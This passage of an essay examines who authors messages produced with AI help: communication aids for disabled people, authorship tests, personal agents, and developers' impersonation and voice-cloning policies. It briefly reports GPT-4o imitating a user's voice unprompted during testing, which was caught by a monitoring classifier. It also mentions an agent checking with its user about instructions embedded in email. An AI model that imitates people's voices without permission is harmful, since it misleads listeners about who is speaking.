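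Software can also record where its words came from. The helpers didn't know about their own influence, so exposing it took experiments with screens and paired pictures. A communication aid can log that the user typed four words, that the model added nine, and that "Manchester City" came from a profile her brother wrote. The log shows who worded the sentence without an experiment, but it doesn't show whether she read it, understood it and wanted to say it.

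On the other hand, a language model can make a helper's influence harder to detect. A helper who cues the sentence "I want to stay here" on a letterboard has to guide someone through 15 letters. If the device offers that sentence as one of three buttons, one slight movement is enough. The evidence from Jaswal's study would also be much weaker, because the software would do the spelling, and cueing one choice in three is far easier than cueing one letter in 26.

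Writing style also becomes weaker evidence. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* looks for signs of the disabled person in the style of a facilitated text, but a model with access to someone's old messages can imitate their favourite phrases. An assistant shouldn't conclude that a sentence is a user's own because it sounds like her, particularly if the assistant was told to sound like her.

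### Three checks on authorship

An assistant should first establish who supplied the content. The device can record whether the user typed each message, selected it from suggestions, or let the system generate it from a partner's speech or a stored profile. Each profile entry should name the person who wrote it, and the user should have a chance to confirm or remove it. For example, asking a user whether she supports Manchester City could prevent months of unwanted conversations about football. To protect her privacy, the device can log the source of each message without keeping her abandoned drafts.

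The next check is whether she can reject what the system offers. A delete button isn't enough if she can't reach it, can't read the sentence, or has a helper who moves her hand towards "accept". Silence should never count as acceptance, so a device that speaks its best guess after a few seconds fails this check.

A clinician setting up the device can test whether the user rejects wrong answers by asking her a question and offering four answers, only one of them true. If she can't read, the device can speak the options privately or show them as symbols she knows. She should also have a "none of these" button, and some sets should contain no true answer. If she picked one of the four answers at random each time, she would have about one chance in a thousand of getting five sets that contain a true answer all right. Neither the helper nor the model may have access to the answers, because either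 could steer her to them.

The last check compares what the user knows with what her helpers know, as the message-passing test does. While the helper is out of the room and the device's camera and microphone are off, a clinician shows her a photograph of a dog on a beach. Once the helper is back and the device is on again, somebody asks her what she saw. If "dog" or "beach" appears, and neither was on a list of suggestions, the information came from her. The clinician can also put a harmless false detail in a test copy of her profile, such as soup for lunch when she had pasta. If the device then says in her name that she enjoyed the soup, the words came from the profile and she didn't catch the mistake. She should agree to these checks beforehand, and researchers would need to try them with many users before anyone relied on them.

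A pass shows that she can communicate her own information with that helper and software, but she may still accept other sentences without reading them. A failure might mean that she was tired, had forgotten the photograph or couldn't find the word, so it doesn't show that she lacks capacity. Repeated false details from the profile are stronger evidence than repeated blank answers that the words are not her own.

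An assistant that receives only text can't see who is typing. It shouldn't judge this from the quality of the writing, since disabled people can write well and helpers can write badly. An ordinary message containing a fact the helper supposedly didn't know isn't reliable proof that the person wrote it either. Saloviita and colleagues note that supporters have long cited such messages. These stories remain anecdotes unless someone controlled what the helper had seen or heard.

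### Keeping tests out of everyday conversation

If a speech device asked a slow typist a security question before every remark, the conversation would be over before she could join it. People who speak with their mouths repeat gossip, borrow phrases and agree to things they weren't listening to, and nobody makes them prove their words are their own before making an everyday request.

Constant checking may also teach listeners to doubt the person using a communication aid. DePaul, Cabrera and colleagues raise this problem in *Who said it?*, a paper on robots and communication aids. If listeners attribute a message to the system, they may discount what the user meant. A device that read out the source of every sentence could therefore harm a user who had chosen each one carefully. The record of sources should stay private unless the user shares it or there is a serious dispute about what she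 said.

The software should do most of the checking, since it can log sources and wait for a clear selection without asking the person anything extra. The person should take active tests at set-up, and again when a new helper, a new model or a change in their health makes the old result unreliable. Otherwise, an assistant should ask for further evidence only if someone else could have supplied the message and other people will rely on it for something serious, such as a large payment, a legal statement or permission to use the person's voice. A woman who types by herself, with no suggestions from anyone, should not be asked for further evidence even in these serious cases, because no one else could have supplied her message.

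Stephen Camarata, a speech scientist at Vanderbilt University, told The Transmitter that researchers need a "standard protocol" for validating authorship, which they would disclose at scientific meetings. A version for communication aids could spare users repeated challenges from different banks and hospitals, which could all rely on one good assessment until something changed. But users should never have to show an assessment before people will talk to them.

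Facilitated messages have contained false accusations of abuse, but a disabled person who depends on a helper may also be reporting real abuse, possibly by that helper. An assistant should refer such an allegation to people who can protect the disabled person and question her by a method that neither the helper nor the accused controls. It shouldn't discard the allegation or treat it as established testimony.

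If a user declines a test, the assistant should keep speaking for her in conversation. But if the message is an instruction to move her savings, the assistant can ask the bank to confirm the transfer with her in person, using whatever signals she can give without the helper.

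## Who may change or compose the person's words

A communication aid can alter a user's message before the listener hears it, even when nobody doubts that the message came from her. It might correct "tomorow", guess the end of a word or turn three words into a polite paragraph. Each kind of help saves her effort but gives the software a larger part in what other people hear.

The table orders seven kinds of help by how much the software contributes. The last column is a proposal based on the AAC norms described below, because the field has no agreed code for AI. *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)* (Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller, 2024) reports that members of the AAC community at a British conference broadly supported such a code but questioned what it should contain.

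| Kind of help | What the software contributes | What the user controls | Approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim speech | Pronunciation and pacing | Every word and when to say it | Pressing "speak" |
| Spelling repair | A corrected word | The wording, if she can see and undo the change | None for an obvious typo; a deliberate choice if the meaning could change |
| Word prediction | The next word or the rest of one | Which words to accept | Selecting each word |
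| Expansion of a few words | Grammar, linking words and often tone | The key words | Reading the whole sentence and selecting it |
| Choice among drafts | Whole messages, perhaps with ideas she hadn't had | Which draft to use, if any | Selecting one, with "none of these" equally easy to reach |
| Text approved in advance | The moment of delivery | The exact words and the occasions for them | Approving both the text and the occasion |
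| Live replies under standing permission | The words and the timing | Limits she set beforehand | Permission covering the people, subjects and commitments involved |

The order doesn't rank changes by risk. If someone types "I cant come" and the device changes "cant" to "can", it reverses her answer by dropping one letter, while a whole paragraph it writes about the weather may do no harm.

Even verbatim speech takes some checking. In a 2026 Microsoft study, *I did not know people talk without thinking about it*, Beneteau, Curtis and colleagues interviewed nine adults who use speech-generating devices in meetings. The participants rehearsed stored phrases, misspelled words on purpose so the device would pronounce them correctly, and added commas to create pauses. One avoided saying certain things because the device's pronunciation was embarrassing.

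### Rude, unwelcome and unhelpful remarks

The *Communication Bill of Rights*, from an American coalition called the National Joint Committee for the Communication Needs of Persons with Severe Disabilities (NJC), sets out the rights of people who communicate in these ways. They include the right to working AAC at all times, the right not to be spoken for while present, and the right to a response when they communicate, even if they can't have what they want. For example, a care home may refuse a resident another whisky, but her device still has to let her ask for it.

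People have these rights whether or not they are polite. Holyfield, Light and colleagues (2025), in *External challenges for individuals who need or use AAC*, quote an AAC user whose teachers began with "wants and needs" when the learner wanted to joke and talk about feelings. A vocabulary of requests is convenient for carers, but it limits the person's conversations.

Software may still treat suggested words differently from words the user types. Tobias Weinberg, a researcher at Cornell Tech, lost his speech at 15 and talks by typing on his phone. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) describes how he and his colleagues trained a language model on his messages. They removed swearing and other offensive material from the training data, though he could still type whatever he liked. They did this partly for privacy and partly because he didn't trust the model to swear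 at the right moment.

A communication aid can follow the same rule by never suggesting an insult but always speaking one that the user types. ElevenLabs did the reverse when it warned Joyce Esser about "arse", a word she had chosen herself. If a writing assistant won't compose an insult, it should tell the user and leave her text alone, because silently softening the text would make her say something she hadn't decided to say.

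### Who may edit the device

Many AAC users can't spell well enough to type whatever they want. Griffiths and colleagues explain that these users rely on words and symbols that designers, therapists or relatives have stored. Whoever edits the device therefore partly decides what its user can say.

Guidance from the NJC (2025) tells professionals to work with individuals and their families and to choose symbols that reflect the person's culture and identity. *Just Ask AAC Users*, published by the communication app company AssistiveWare, advises people to ask before looking inside someone's device or reading the message history. A daughter who opens her father's device to add a new grandchild's name therefore has no general permission to read his earlier messages.

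Relatives and clinicians can suggest vocabulary for the user to try, and she can keep what she wants. They should get her agreement before storing a sentence that begins with "I", because pressing it will present the sentence as hers. Facts they want strangers to know, such as an allergy, can go on a page headed "Information from Anna's family". Nobody should delete a word because they dislike hearing it. Parents reasonably have more say over a young child's device, but the child still needs words to refuse, to name body parts and to report being hurt by someone.

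Moving a word on a communication board can be almost as disruptive as deleting it, because experienced users learn where each word is and reach for it without searching. Zisk and Niemeijer (2025) point out in *Let's Look Before We Leap* that an AI system that rearranges a board disrupts these learned movements just as a person would, except that the user may not know it happened. The device should ask the user before moving words and let them restore the old layout.

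The supplier can also change how a person sounds. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* reports that Weinberg had spent a long time refining an AI-generated Argentine voice when ElevenLabs updated its model, and the accent began to shift mid-sentence. Most of the 53 AAC users surveyed for the study, in eight countries, found their current voice adequate for practical purposes, but a majority rated it poorly for ease of personalisation.

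When suppliers update a voice, they should keep the old version available until the user has heard the new one and chosen it, because the user may not consider a more natural voice an improvement. One participant in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), a study of nonbinary users of speech devices, wanted a voice that was unsettlingly artificial.

### Working out a message together

Users can still have help composing messages when editing is limited. In co-construction, an AAC user and a conversation partner work out a message together, as Chil and his daughter-in-law did with the remark about the snow.

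Zyteq, an Australian supplier of communication aids, gives another example on its blog. A young woman called Trinity Joy kept repeating "IV". Her conversation partner guessed aloud that she needed surgery and didn't want it because she hated IVs, and she nodded. When she then entered "IV" into her device's AI "Expand" tool, it offered nothing particularly meaningful. Unlike her partner, the tool couldn't draw on the situation or her reactions, only on the two letters.

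The partner also phrased her guess as a question, in her own voice, and waited for an answer. Software can do the same by privately showing "Do you mean that you don't want the operation?" and saying nothing aloud until the user responds. *It's Complicated* suggests that familiar partners could contribute words to a device's predictions while the user makes the final choice. The device should then label those words as the partner's, so that the user knows whose guess she is accepting.

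A person who chooses to rely on someone else keeps control. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a review of research on assistive technology, distinguishes acting by one's own will from acting without help, and finds that AAC users act by their own will when they choose which help to use. A man who tells his wife "you explain it" has made a decision about his own speech, and she can then explain it as herself.

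AI systems need to be more cautious with children, because a child may not have a complete thought before finding the words for it. Griffiths and colleagues describe a therapist who used a photograph and questions such as "How were you feeling that day?" to help a child tell a story one word at a time. If a language model turned the child's first word into a fluent adult sentence, it would finish the story before the child had worked out what to say.

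### How much control users give up for speed

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) asked 12 AAC users to try live suggestions from a language model for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and requesting help. Given the question "how is it going?" and the typed answer "OK", the software offered four replies, including "It's going pretty OK" and "I'm doing well, thanks". Participants thought such phrases could save time and effort but wanted them to match their own style. The second reply is more cheerful than "OK", which someone having a bad week might have chosen deliberately.

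*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023) tested SpeakFaster, a Google system that expands heavily abbreviated text, such as just the first letter of each word. In a simulation, it saved 57 per cent more movements than an ordinary predictive keyboard. Nineteen people who didn't need AAC made similar savings when typing by hand, but their overall speed changed little. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29 to 60 per cent faster than with their usual kind of keyboard.

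Each letter takes a lot of effort to type by eye, so saving one helps more. Zisk and Niemeijer argue on similar grounds that language models mostly benefit people with severe physical disabilities who read well, because the tools replace the effort of typing with the effort of checking. That checking is essential because "I do want to go" and "I don't want to go" shorten to the same initials.

Users face the most pressure to give up control when they joke, because a late punchline fails. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven AAC users about humour, and five of them then tested up to four interfaces in conversations lasting 6 to 12 minutes. With one interface, users selected the remarks they wanted to joke about, picked keywords and edited the suggestions. The most automatic interface offered a joke based on the recent conversation.

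The paper concludes that users will trade control for speed when timing is critical, but the evidence is thin. Only four people tried the automatic version. Two liked it best because it was simple. Another asked it for new jokes at least 24 times, used three after editing them, and otherwise typed their own. The fourth ignored it, apparently because his on-screen keyboard covered the suggestions.

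One of the two who liked it let the software answer when she was asked for her opinion of pineapple on pizza. It said the combination was strange but delicious. She later said, "It matched my intentions and also influenced it." That influence matters little in an answer about pizza, but it would matter if a social worker had asked whether she liked living with her brother.

Weinberg and colleagues studied his personal model for much longer. They logged 19,764 of his messages over seven months, trained the model on them and had him use it every day for three months in 2025. He accepted suggestions in 153 of the 6,564 messages he wrote with it, or about 2 per cent, and most often took just one word. He averaged 41.7 words a minute with suggestions and 31.4 without, but speeds varied widely and nobody controlled which messages got help, so the model may not have caused the difference. He was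 also a quick typist who had helped design the system, and someone who selects letters with a switch might accept far more suggestions.

Weinberg's diary records that he received 130 suggestions during two hours at an airport and used none. He once accepted a phrase he hadn't intended to say, because it was accurate and useful. At other times the suggestions mentioned his religious background where it didn't belong. Weinberg talks by showing people his screen, so they could read suggestions he hadn't accepted and sometimes mistook them for his words. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me."

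A device should show drafts only to the user until she approves them. She should also be able to switch off recording without losing the use of her voice. While an app was logging his conversations, Weinberg avoided swearing and dark jokes, and he went back to his old notes app to complain about a neighbour.

AAC users disagree about whether AI help with composing speech is worth having. Jade, one of the nine people Beneteau and colleagues interviewed, didn't want AI "because I want to use my own words". John feared that it would strengthen the belief that AAC users don't express their own thoughts. After his speeches, people had asked him how the machine knew what to say. None of the nine used AI to compose speech, so their views were about what they expected it to be like.

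Gavin Clifton, an author who does use it, describes the opposite experience in Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*. He uses it to turn a few keywords into banter because a joke that arrives three topics late isn't the joke he meant to make. He found the slow version of himself less authentic. But he also writes songs with a group that uses no generative tools and takes as long as each song needs. He wants to choose the pace himself, so users should be able to change the level of help between conversations.

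Impatient listeners also create some of the demand for speed. Participants in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* said people who rushed them or wouldn't wait made their devices harder to use. A listener who waits two minutes can give the user more control over her words than a better model would.

### Speech and suggestions through brain implants

Casey Harrell, who has ALS, talks through electrodes that surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted in his brain in 2023. When he tries to speak, software estimates which sounds he is attempting, and language models turn them into likely words. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic copy of his earlier voice reads them aloud. Card and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that the system got 97.5 per cent of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, and that he conversed at about 32 words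 a minute.

At that accuracy, about 22 per cent of ten-word sentences would contain at least one mistake if the mistakes were independent. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure. But because language models tend to produce plausible wording, a wrong sentence may read smoothly, so Harrell needs to see it before anyone hears it. He can end a sentence by selecting a button with his eyes, or the system can end it after he has made no attempt to speak for several seconds. Selecting the button is better evidence of approval than a pause, since he might have paused because he noticed a mistake.

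Another system turned Harrell's brain signals directly into sound in about a fortieth of a second, as Wairagkar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2025. He could stress a word, interject and say words that are not in a dictionary. Listeners understood nearly 60 per cent of his words, compared with about 4 per cent of his unaided speech. Harrell has no time to approve a text before it is spoken, but he hears the words as he produces them and can correct himself as other speakers do.

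Bradford Smith, who also has ALS, has a Neuralink implant that lets him control a computer cursor. In 2025, *MIT Technology Review* reported that he was using xAI's chatbot Grok to draft replies. Software listens to the conversation and suggests answers, and a clone of his old voice speaks the one he picks. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith picked the software's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots.

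The idea came from Grok, but Smith decided to tell the joke. Harrell can compare the words on his screen with a sentence he already had in mind. Smith may be seeing an idea for the first time, so he has to decide whether he agrees with it and whether the wording is right. Selecting a suggestion is enough for a joke, but if a doctor asked how long his chest had hurt, a suggested answer would be safe only if Smith had supplied the duration.

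### "Tired, no visitors, Sunday"

Suppose a woman who types with her eyes enters these four words for her sister. The table shows what her sister might receive at four levels of help.

| Level | Message | What the software added | What needs approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verbatim | "Tired, no visitors, Sunday." | Nothing | Pressing "speak" |
| Expansion | "I'm tired. No visitors on Sunday, please." | Fact: the ban applies to Sunday itself. Tone: "please" | The whole sentence, especially "on" |
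| Draft | "Sorry, I've had a rough week and I'm a bit tired. Could visitors come next Sunday instead?" | Facts: a rough week, and only "a bit" tired. Tone: an apology, and a question where she had refused. Commitment: visitors next Sunday | Both facts, the change of tone and the new date |
| Live reply when the sister offers to visit on Sunday | "I'd love to see you, but I'm worn out. Come on Wednesday at two!" | Facts: she is worn out and free on Wednesday. Tone: eagerness. Commitment: a visit at a set time | The refusal, unless standing permission covers it; everything else separately |

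The original words are ambiguous. She could mean no visitors on Sunday or no visitors until Sunday, and a fluent expansion hides the software's choice between them. Two buttons, "on Sunday" and "until Sunday", would let her choose with a single selection. Adding "please" might also be wrong if she has already asked politely three times.

At two words a minute, she needs two minutes to type her four words and would need three and a half to type the seven-word expansion. If the software gets the expansion wrong and she has to type the sentence herself, the total is five and a half minutes. Ignoring reading time, the tool has to be right more than about 57 per cent of the time to save her time on average. The time it takes to retype a sentence also gives her a strong reason to accept one that is nearly right.

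The device can reduce that pressure by underlining the words it added, letting her remove each with one selection, and keeping her original four words available to be spoken. It should offer the plainest version first and make apologies and warmth optional.

Tiredness makes this more important. *It's Complicated* suggests that people may accept longer predictions as they tire, and that a system could then offer more of them. This would save the woman some effort, but more of her messages would be in the software's words when she was least able to check them. The paper also proposes that users later review their own logs and rate how accurate the assisted messages were and how much control they kept. If she keeps finding apologies she didn't mean, the device should stop suggesting them.

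### Agents that call and write for people

People who have no trouble speaking face the same choices when they use personal AI agents. An agent may answer email, phone a shop or attend a meeting while its user does something else. Eric Yuan, the chief executive of Zoom, has talked about sending a digital version of himself to a video call so that he can go to the beach.

Beneteau and colleagues interviewed AAC users because these users already prepare synthetic speech for meetings they can't fully predict. One user, J, had a stored phrase for moving a discussion to a vote and pressed it when the moment came. An agent speaking for J would decide when to use the phrase, and it might also have to answer an objection that J hadn't foreseen. Approval of a script doesn't cover that answer, so the agent needs standing permission or has to ask.

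Suppose Daniel tells his agent, "Move my dentist's appointment to any afternoon next week." The receptionist offers Thursday at three, and the agent can accept. She asks why he is changing it. "Something came up" would be an invented fact, so the agent should say that Daniel didn't give a reason. She asks whether the tooth still hurts. The agent may have read about the tooth in Daniel's email, but access to the email isn't permission to discuss his health. The receptionist mentions a £40 fee for the late change. Daniel hasn't considered a fee, so the agent should ask him before agreeing.

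"Deal with my messages" is too vague to settle any of these points. A usable standing permission might be: "Until 31 January, tell my family whether I'm free, using my calendar. Don't accept invitations or explain why I'm busy." It specifies the audience, the subject, the source of the facts and an end date, and it rules out commitments. As with Maria Lopes's consent, applying some of these limits takes judgement. If the agent is unsure whether "Sunday should be fine" would count as accepting an invitation, it should ask.

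The person the agent is talking to can't widen the permission. If a supplier tells the agent that Daniel has already agreed to a higher price, the agent should check with Daniel. It should do the same if an email contains instructions addressed to it.

An agent can often avoid speaking as Daniel. It can tell the receptionist, "Daniel can come on Thursday at three," which gives her what she needs without suggesting that he is on the line. Some messages matter mainly because a particular person took the trouble to write them. An agent can help Daniel draft a condolence letter to a friend, but it shouldn't send one he hasn't read, even if he has given it broad permission to answer his mail.

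If the agent asks Daniel to approve every sentence, he will probably start approving them without reading. It should handle routine replies that his permission covers, and ask him before making new commitments, sharing private facts or saying how he feels. Afterwards it should list what it promised, then summarise the rest. Beneteau and colleagues recommend that agents also flag possible misunderstandings for follow-up. Their participants already follow up on misunderstandings, often by email. J writes to colleagues whenever a host ends a meeting while J is still typing. An agent should send Daniel's corrections to everyone who received the original message.

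An AAC user might use the same kind of agent to keep her place in a fast conversation. Her permission for it to speak should end as soon as she starts composing her own message. The agent should then stop talking, tell the others that she is typing, and leave the next turn to her.

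## What AI developers' policies allow and forbid

Daniel's agent and an AAC user's device may both run on a model that another company supplies, and that company has its own rules about speaking for people. Most developers publish a usage policy that tells customers what they may do with a product, and they enforce it by blocking requests, warning people or closing accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave in a conversation. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has a similar purpose for the company's model, Claude, although some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit it.

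Most rules that affect voices address deception, meaning whether listeners will be mistaken about who is speaking. They deal much less with whether the person being spoken for authorised the words.

### Six developers' rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using a person's likeness or voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not cover an unauthorised copy that nobody could mistake for real. A separate item bans deceit, fraud and impersonation in general.

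Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids impersonating real people to falsely attribute content to them or to mislead audiences about its origin. It also forbids convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they aren't. The policy exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating a person, "living or dead", in order to deceive and without explicit disclosure.

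Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of downloadable models released in 2025, bans impersonating someone "without consent, authorization, or legal right". xAI's 2025 policy barred customers from violating a person's right of publicity, which in many American states lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Microsoft's and xAI's cloning products also include the consent steps described earlier.

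| Developer | What triggers the rule | Whose consent counts | Who checks | Public figures, the dead and parody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (20 November 2026) | A likeness or voice that could pass as real; any impersonation or deceit | The person copied | OpenAI, by monitoring use | No separate rule for the dead or parody; no political campaigning |
| Anthropic (12 November 2026) | Impersonation meant to mislead | Consent isn't mentioned | Anthropic monitors use; businesses must disclose AI agents | Extra rules for candidates and officials; disclosed parody is exempt |
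| Google (in force in late 2026) | Undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Consent isn't part of the rule | Google, through software and human reviewers | Covers the dead; disclosed parody is outside the ban |
| Meta, Llama 4 (2025) | Impersonating another person | That person, unless the user has other authority or a legal right | Whoever runs the downloaded model | A parodist might claim a legal right |
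| Microsoft, personal voice | Making any clone | The speaker | The business submits a recorded statement | A dead person can't record one |
| xAI (2025), with Custom Voices | Violating the right of publicity; making a clone | The holder of the right; the speaker | xAI checks a live passphrase for clones made in its console | Depends largely on local law |

The differences matter most when a person has consented but listeners are still misled, as with the sales manager whose voice clone phones suppliers without disclosing that it is AI. OpenAI's likeness rule doesn't cover her case, because she agreed, though the general ban on deceit might. Her consent makes no difference under Anthropic's current policy, but it would have under the June 2024 version, which banned misleading impersonation only when it was "without consent or legal right". The current policy also requires any business whose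 agent talks directly to outsiders to tell them the agent is AI, either when the session starts or in the product's interface. The supplier would then know he was talking to AI before he mentioned his flooded warehouse.

Anthropic's version is better for the supplier, but it drops consent from the rule, which makes it harder to apply to people who speak through software. A patient might give her device standing permission to answer routine questions in her cloned voice while she types something longer. Her friend may think she composed each answer. The policy doesn't address whether this misleads him about the origin of the words.

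Google's and Anthropic's policies consider the user's intent, while OpenAI's likeness rule depends on whether the result could confuse people. Suppose a comedian imitates a real person in a sketch and doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If someone reposts ten plausible seconds of it, OpenAI's rule could still apply to the original, so he might have to make every line an obvious joke. A rule based on effects protects strangers better but leaves satirists less sure of what they may make.

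Disclosing the use of AI is enough to satisfy most of these rules. The AI video of Christopher Pelkey included that disclosure, so it would probably have complied with the impersonation rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. However, the Arizona appeal judges held that no disclaimer could fix what was wrong with it.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter rules for elections. Anthropic's customers may not make content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or official, or send voters automated calls at scale that hide their artificial origin. These rules would have covered the New Hampshire robocall in President Biden's voice. OpenAI bans all use of its services for political campaigning, so a candidate couldn't use them for campaign calls in her own cloned voice, even with a clear announcement that the voice is artificial.

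### What the models are told to do

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, and no customer can override them. Next come OpenAI's adjustable rules, then the instructions of the business using the model, then those of the person talking to it.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to mislead users or third parties, but made this a user-level rule, which an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions to the Spec in December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. The announced changes mostly concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their abilities.

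Root rules do forbid helping with illicit acts, and one example comes close to speaking in another person's name. A user asks how to replicate a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The claim may be valid, but the doctor hasn't approved the document. The model should refuse to help with the signature and offer help with an appeal or with contacting the hospital's billing office.

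The text beginning "Hi, it's Mum" is harder to judge, because a fraudster and a mother with a new phone could both send it. OpenAI's Spec tells the model to assume good intentions if the purpose is unclear, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The Spec explains that scams depend mostly on how people use a text after the model has written it, so OpenAI deals with them mainly by other means, such as action against accounts.

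That instruction conflicts less than it may seem to with the questions recommended in earlier sections, such as whether a mother will read and sign the letter her son has requested. Whoever the user is, the answer determines whether to write the letter as "I", for the mother to sign, or openly from her son. The Spec permits questions that help the model do the job properly, and encourages a check before an agent does something hard to undo, such as sending an email.

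Anthropic's constitution is stricter about the model's own honesty. It says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This rule covers sincere statements, not role-play or persuasive writing that a user has asked for. An agent built on Claude therefore shouldn't tell a receptionist that it is Daniel. Drafting a message for Daniel to send under his own name doesn't break this rule, because he is the one making the statement. Any objection to the draft would have to be based on the harm it might do.

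### Sora 2 as a test of opt-in consent

OpenAI released Sora 2, which generates video with sound, and an invitation-only app for sharing the videos at the end of September 2025. A user who wanted to appear in videos first recorded herself moving and speaking. The app built a reusable copy of her face and voice, which OpenAI at first called a cameo. She decided who could use it and could later withdraw access.

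In some ways this consent process was better than those of most voice-cloning services. The person herself gave permission, in a recording made for the purpose. She could allow her friends and exclude strangers, and could withdraw permission without asking a customer of the company to delete anything.

Sora's opt-in system failed to protect the American actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that users made deepfakes of him without his consent or payment. He took the matter to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), its president, Sean Astin, warned of "massive misappropriation" of performers' identities, and United Talent Agency called such use "exploitation, not innovation".

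OpenAI's stated policy had required living people to opt in from the start, so the problem was enforcement. A cameo controlled access only to the likeness a person had registered. But a video model trained on a lot of footage may already be able to produce a famous actor's face and voice from a description, without a cameo. To enforce the policy, OpenAI also had to recognise people who had never registered and block their likenesses in the output. Cranston's case showed that its filters didn't do this reliably.

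OpenAI deliberately set a weaker rule for the dead. It let users generate historical figures, and within weeks the families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. were objecting. The company paused videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could ask for their exclusion. The system was therefore opt-in for the living but opt-out for the dead. A famous estate has lawyers who notice such videos and know whom to contact, while a minor actor's family may learn about one only when somebody forwards it.

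On 20 October 2025, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and three talent organisations. The statement promised stronger safeguards and recognised that artists, performers and individuals have "the right to determine how and whether they can be simulated". Cranston said he was grateful, but *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's website, questioned whether acting first and adding protections afterwards served the public.

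That criticism is fair, though it fits OpenAI's treatment of dead people better than Cranston's case. OpenAI chose a rule for King that required someone else to complain, whereas it had the right rule for Cranston but launched before it could enforce that rule.

OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" and let users animate uploaded photographs. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*, people in characters could still decide who used their face and voice, and revoke access, but someone uploading another person's photograph only had to attest that the person had agreed. Consumer Reports found this kind of tick box easy to get past in voice cloning. To compensate, OpenAI moderated videos made from such photographs more strictly and watermarked any that users shared.

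In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Its general rule on likeness still applies to its other products.

### Keeping a voice model to approved voices

OpenAI had to keep every real person who hadn't consented out of Sora's videos, and there are too many such people to list. For spoken conversation, it had already chosen the easier task of allowing a few voices and blocking all others.

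OpenAI's GPT-4o system card, a safety report from August 2024, explains why this was necessary. GPT-4o took in and produced audio directly, so it could imitate a voice it had just heard without a separate cloning product. In rare cases during testing, it switched unprompted from its usual voice to an imitation of the user's.

OpenAI combined several safeguards. It trained the model on examples in the approved voices and gave it a sample of the approved voice at the start of each conversation. While the model was talking, a separate classifier compared its output with that voice and ended the conversation if they didn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the approved voice. About 4 per cent of its alarms were false in English, and about 5 per cent in other languages.

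These results look far better than those for the speaker verification described earlier, but the task was simpler. The classifier only had to recognise a few voices that OpenAI had chosen and recorded well. It didn't have to identify unknown speakers or determine whether they had consented. An impostor couldn't get a voice added to the list by claiming permission.

The same rule would have excluded Alexis Bogan, the patient who got her voice back through a different OpenAI system. She needed a model to speak in the voice of someone outside the list, which the classifier was meant to prevent. ConductAtlas' *Voice Impersonation and Cloning Risk*, a summary of the card, points out that the restriction to preset voices wasn't permanent and might not apply in every product.

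An approved list also depends on how the company chooses the voices on it. FIRE's *Can someone own a voice?* describes how the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI in May 2024 of appropriating her voice for Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and withdrew Sky. If that account is right, the actress who made the recording had consented, but listeners took the voice for Johansson's. Software that checks whether a model is using Sky correctly can't settle that dispute.

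OpenAI has since relaxed the approach by letting eligible customers add a voice with a consent recording. In September 2026 it made GPT-Live 1, a model that can listen and talk at the same time, generally available to developers. The announcement in OpenAI's *Release notes* covers the price and how the model passes work to other systems, but not how OpenAI keeps it from imitating people. The 2024 error rates may not apply to this model, particularly because a system that listens continuously has more chances to pick up a voice it shouldn't copy.

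### What the norms of communication aids would add

AAC professionals care about who wrote a message, who may change it and when to ask the person again. Developers' policies address authorship mainly where somebody might get undeserved credit. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, and Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution. Neither policy has a rule for cases where a user selects "I'm happy here" by accident and the device speaks it to a social worker.

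Anthropic's rules for high-risk advice come a little closer to requiring verified consent. If a business uses Claude to prepare a legal document for someone to sign, a qualified person must review it first, and the signer must know that AI was involved. The reviewer is responsible for whether the document is accurate and appropriate. But if the signer communicates by blinking and a relative fills in the form for her, someone also needs to establish that the instructions came from her.

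OpenAI's Model Spec includes useful guidance on editing, though it was written for other purposes. When a user asks for a different accent, the model should change only how it sounds. It should also translate a user's question about where to buy cannabis without adding anything, even though it would refuse to give many kinds of advice about illegal drugs. This is close to the interpreters' rule against tidying up what people say.

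Another example in the Spec shows how its aims differ from a speech therapist's. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should ask about their memories and the tone she wants, because a generic card wouldn't be much use. A therapist would ask the same questions, but would also want to avoid attributing affection to her that she hadn't expressed. This matters more when the sender can't easily cross a line out.

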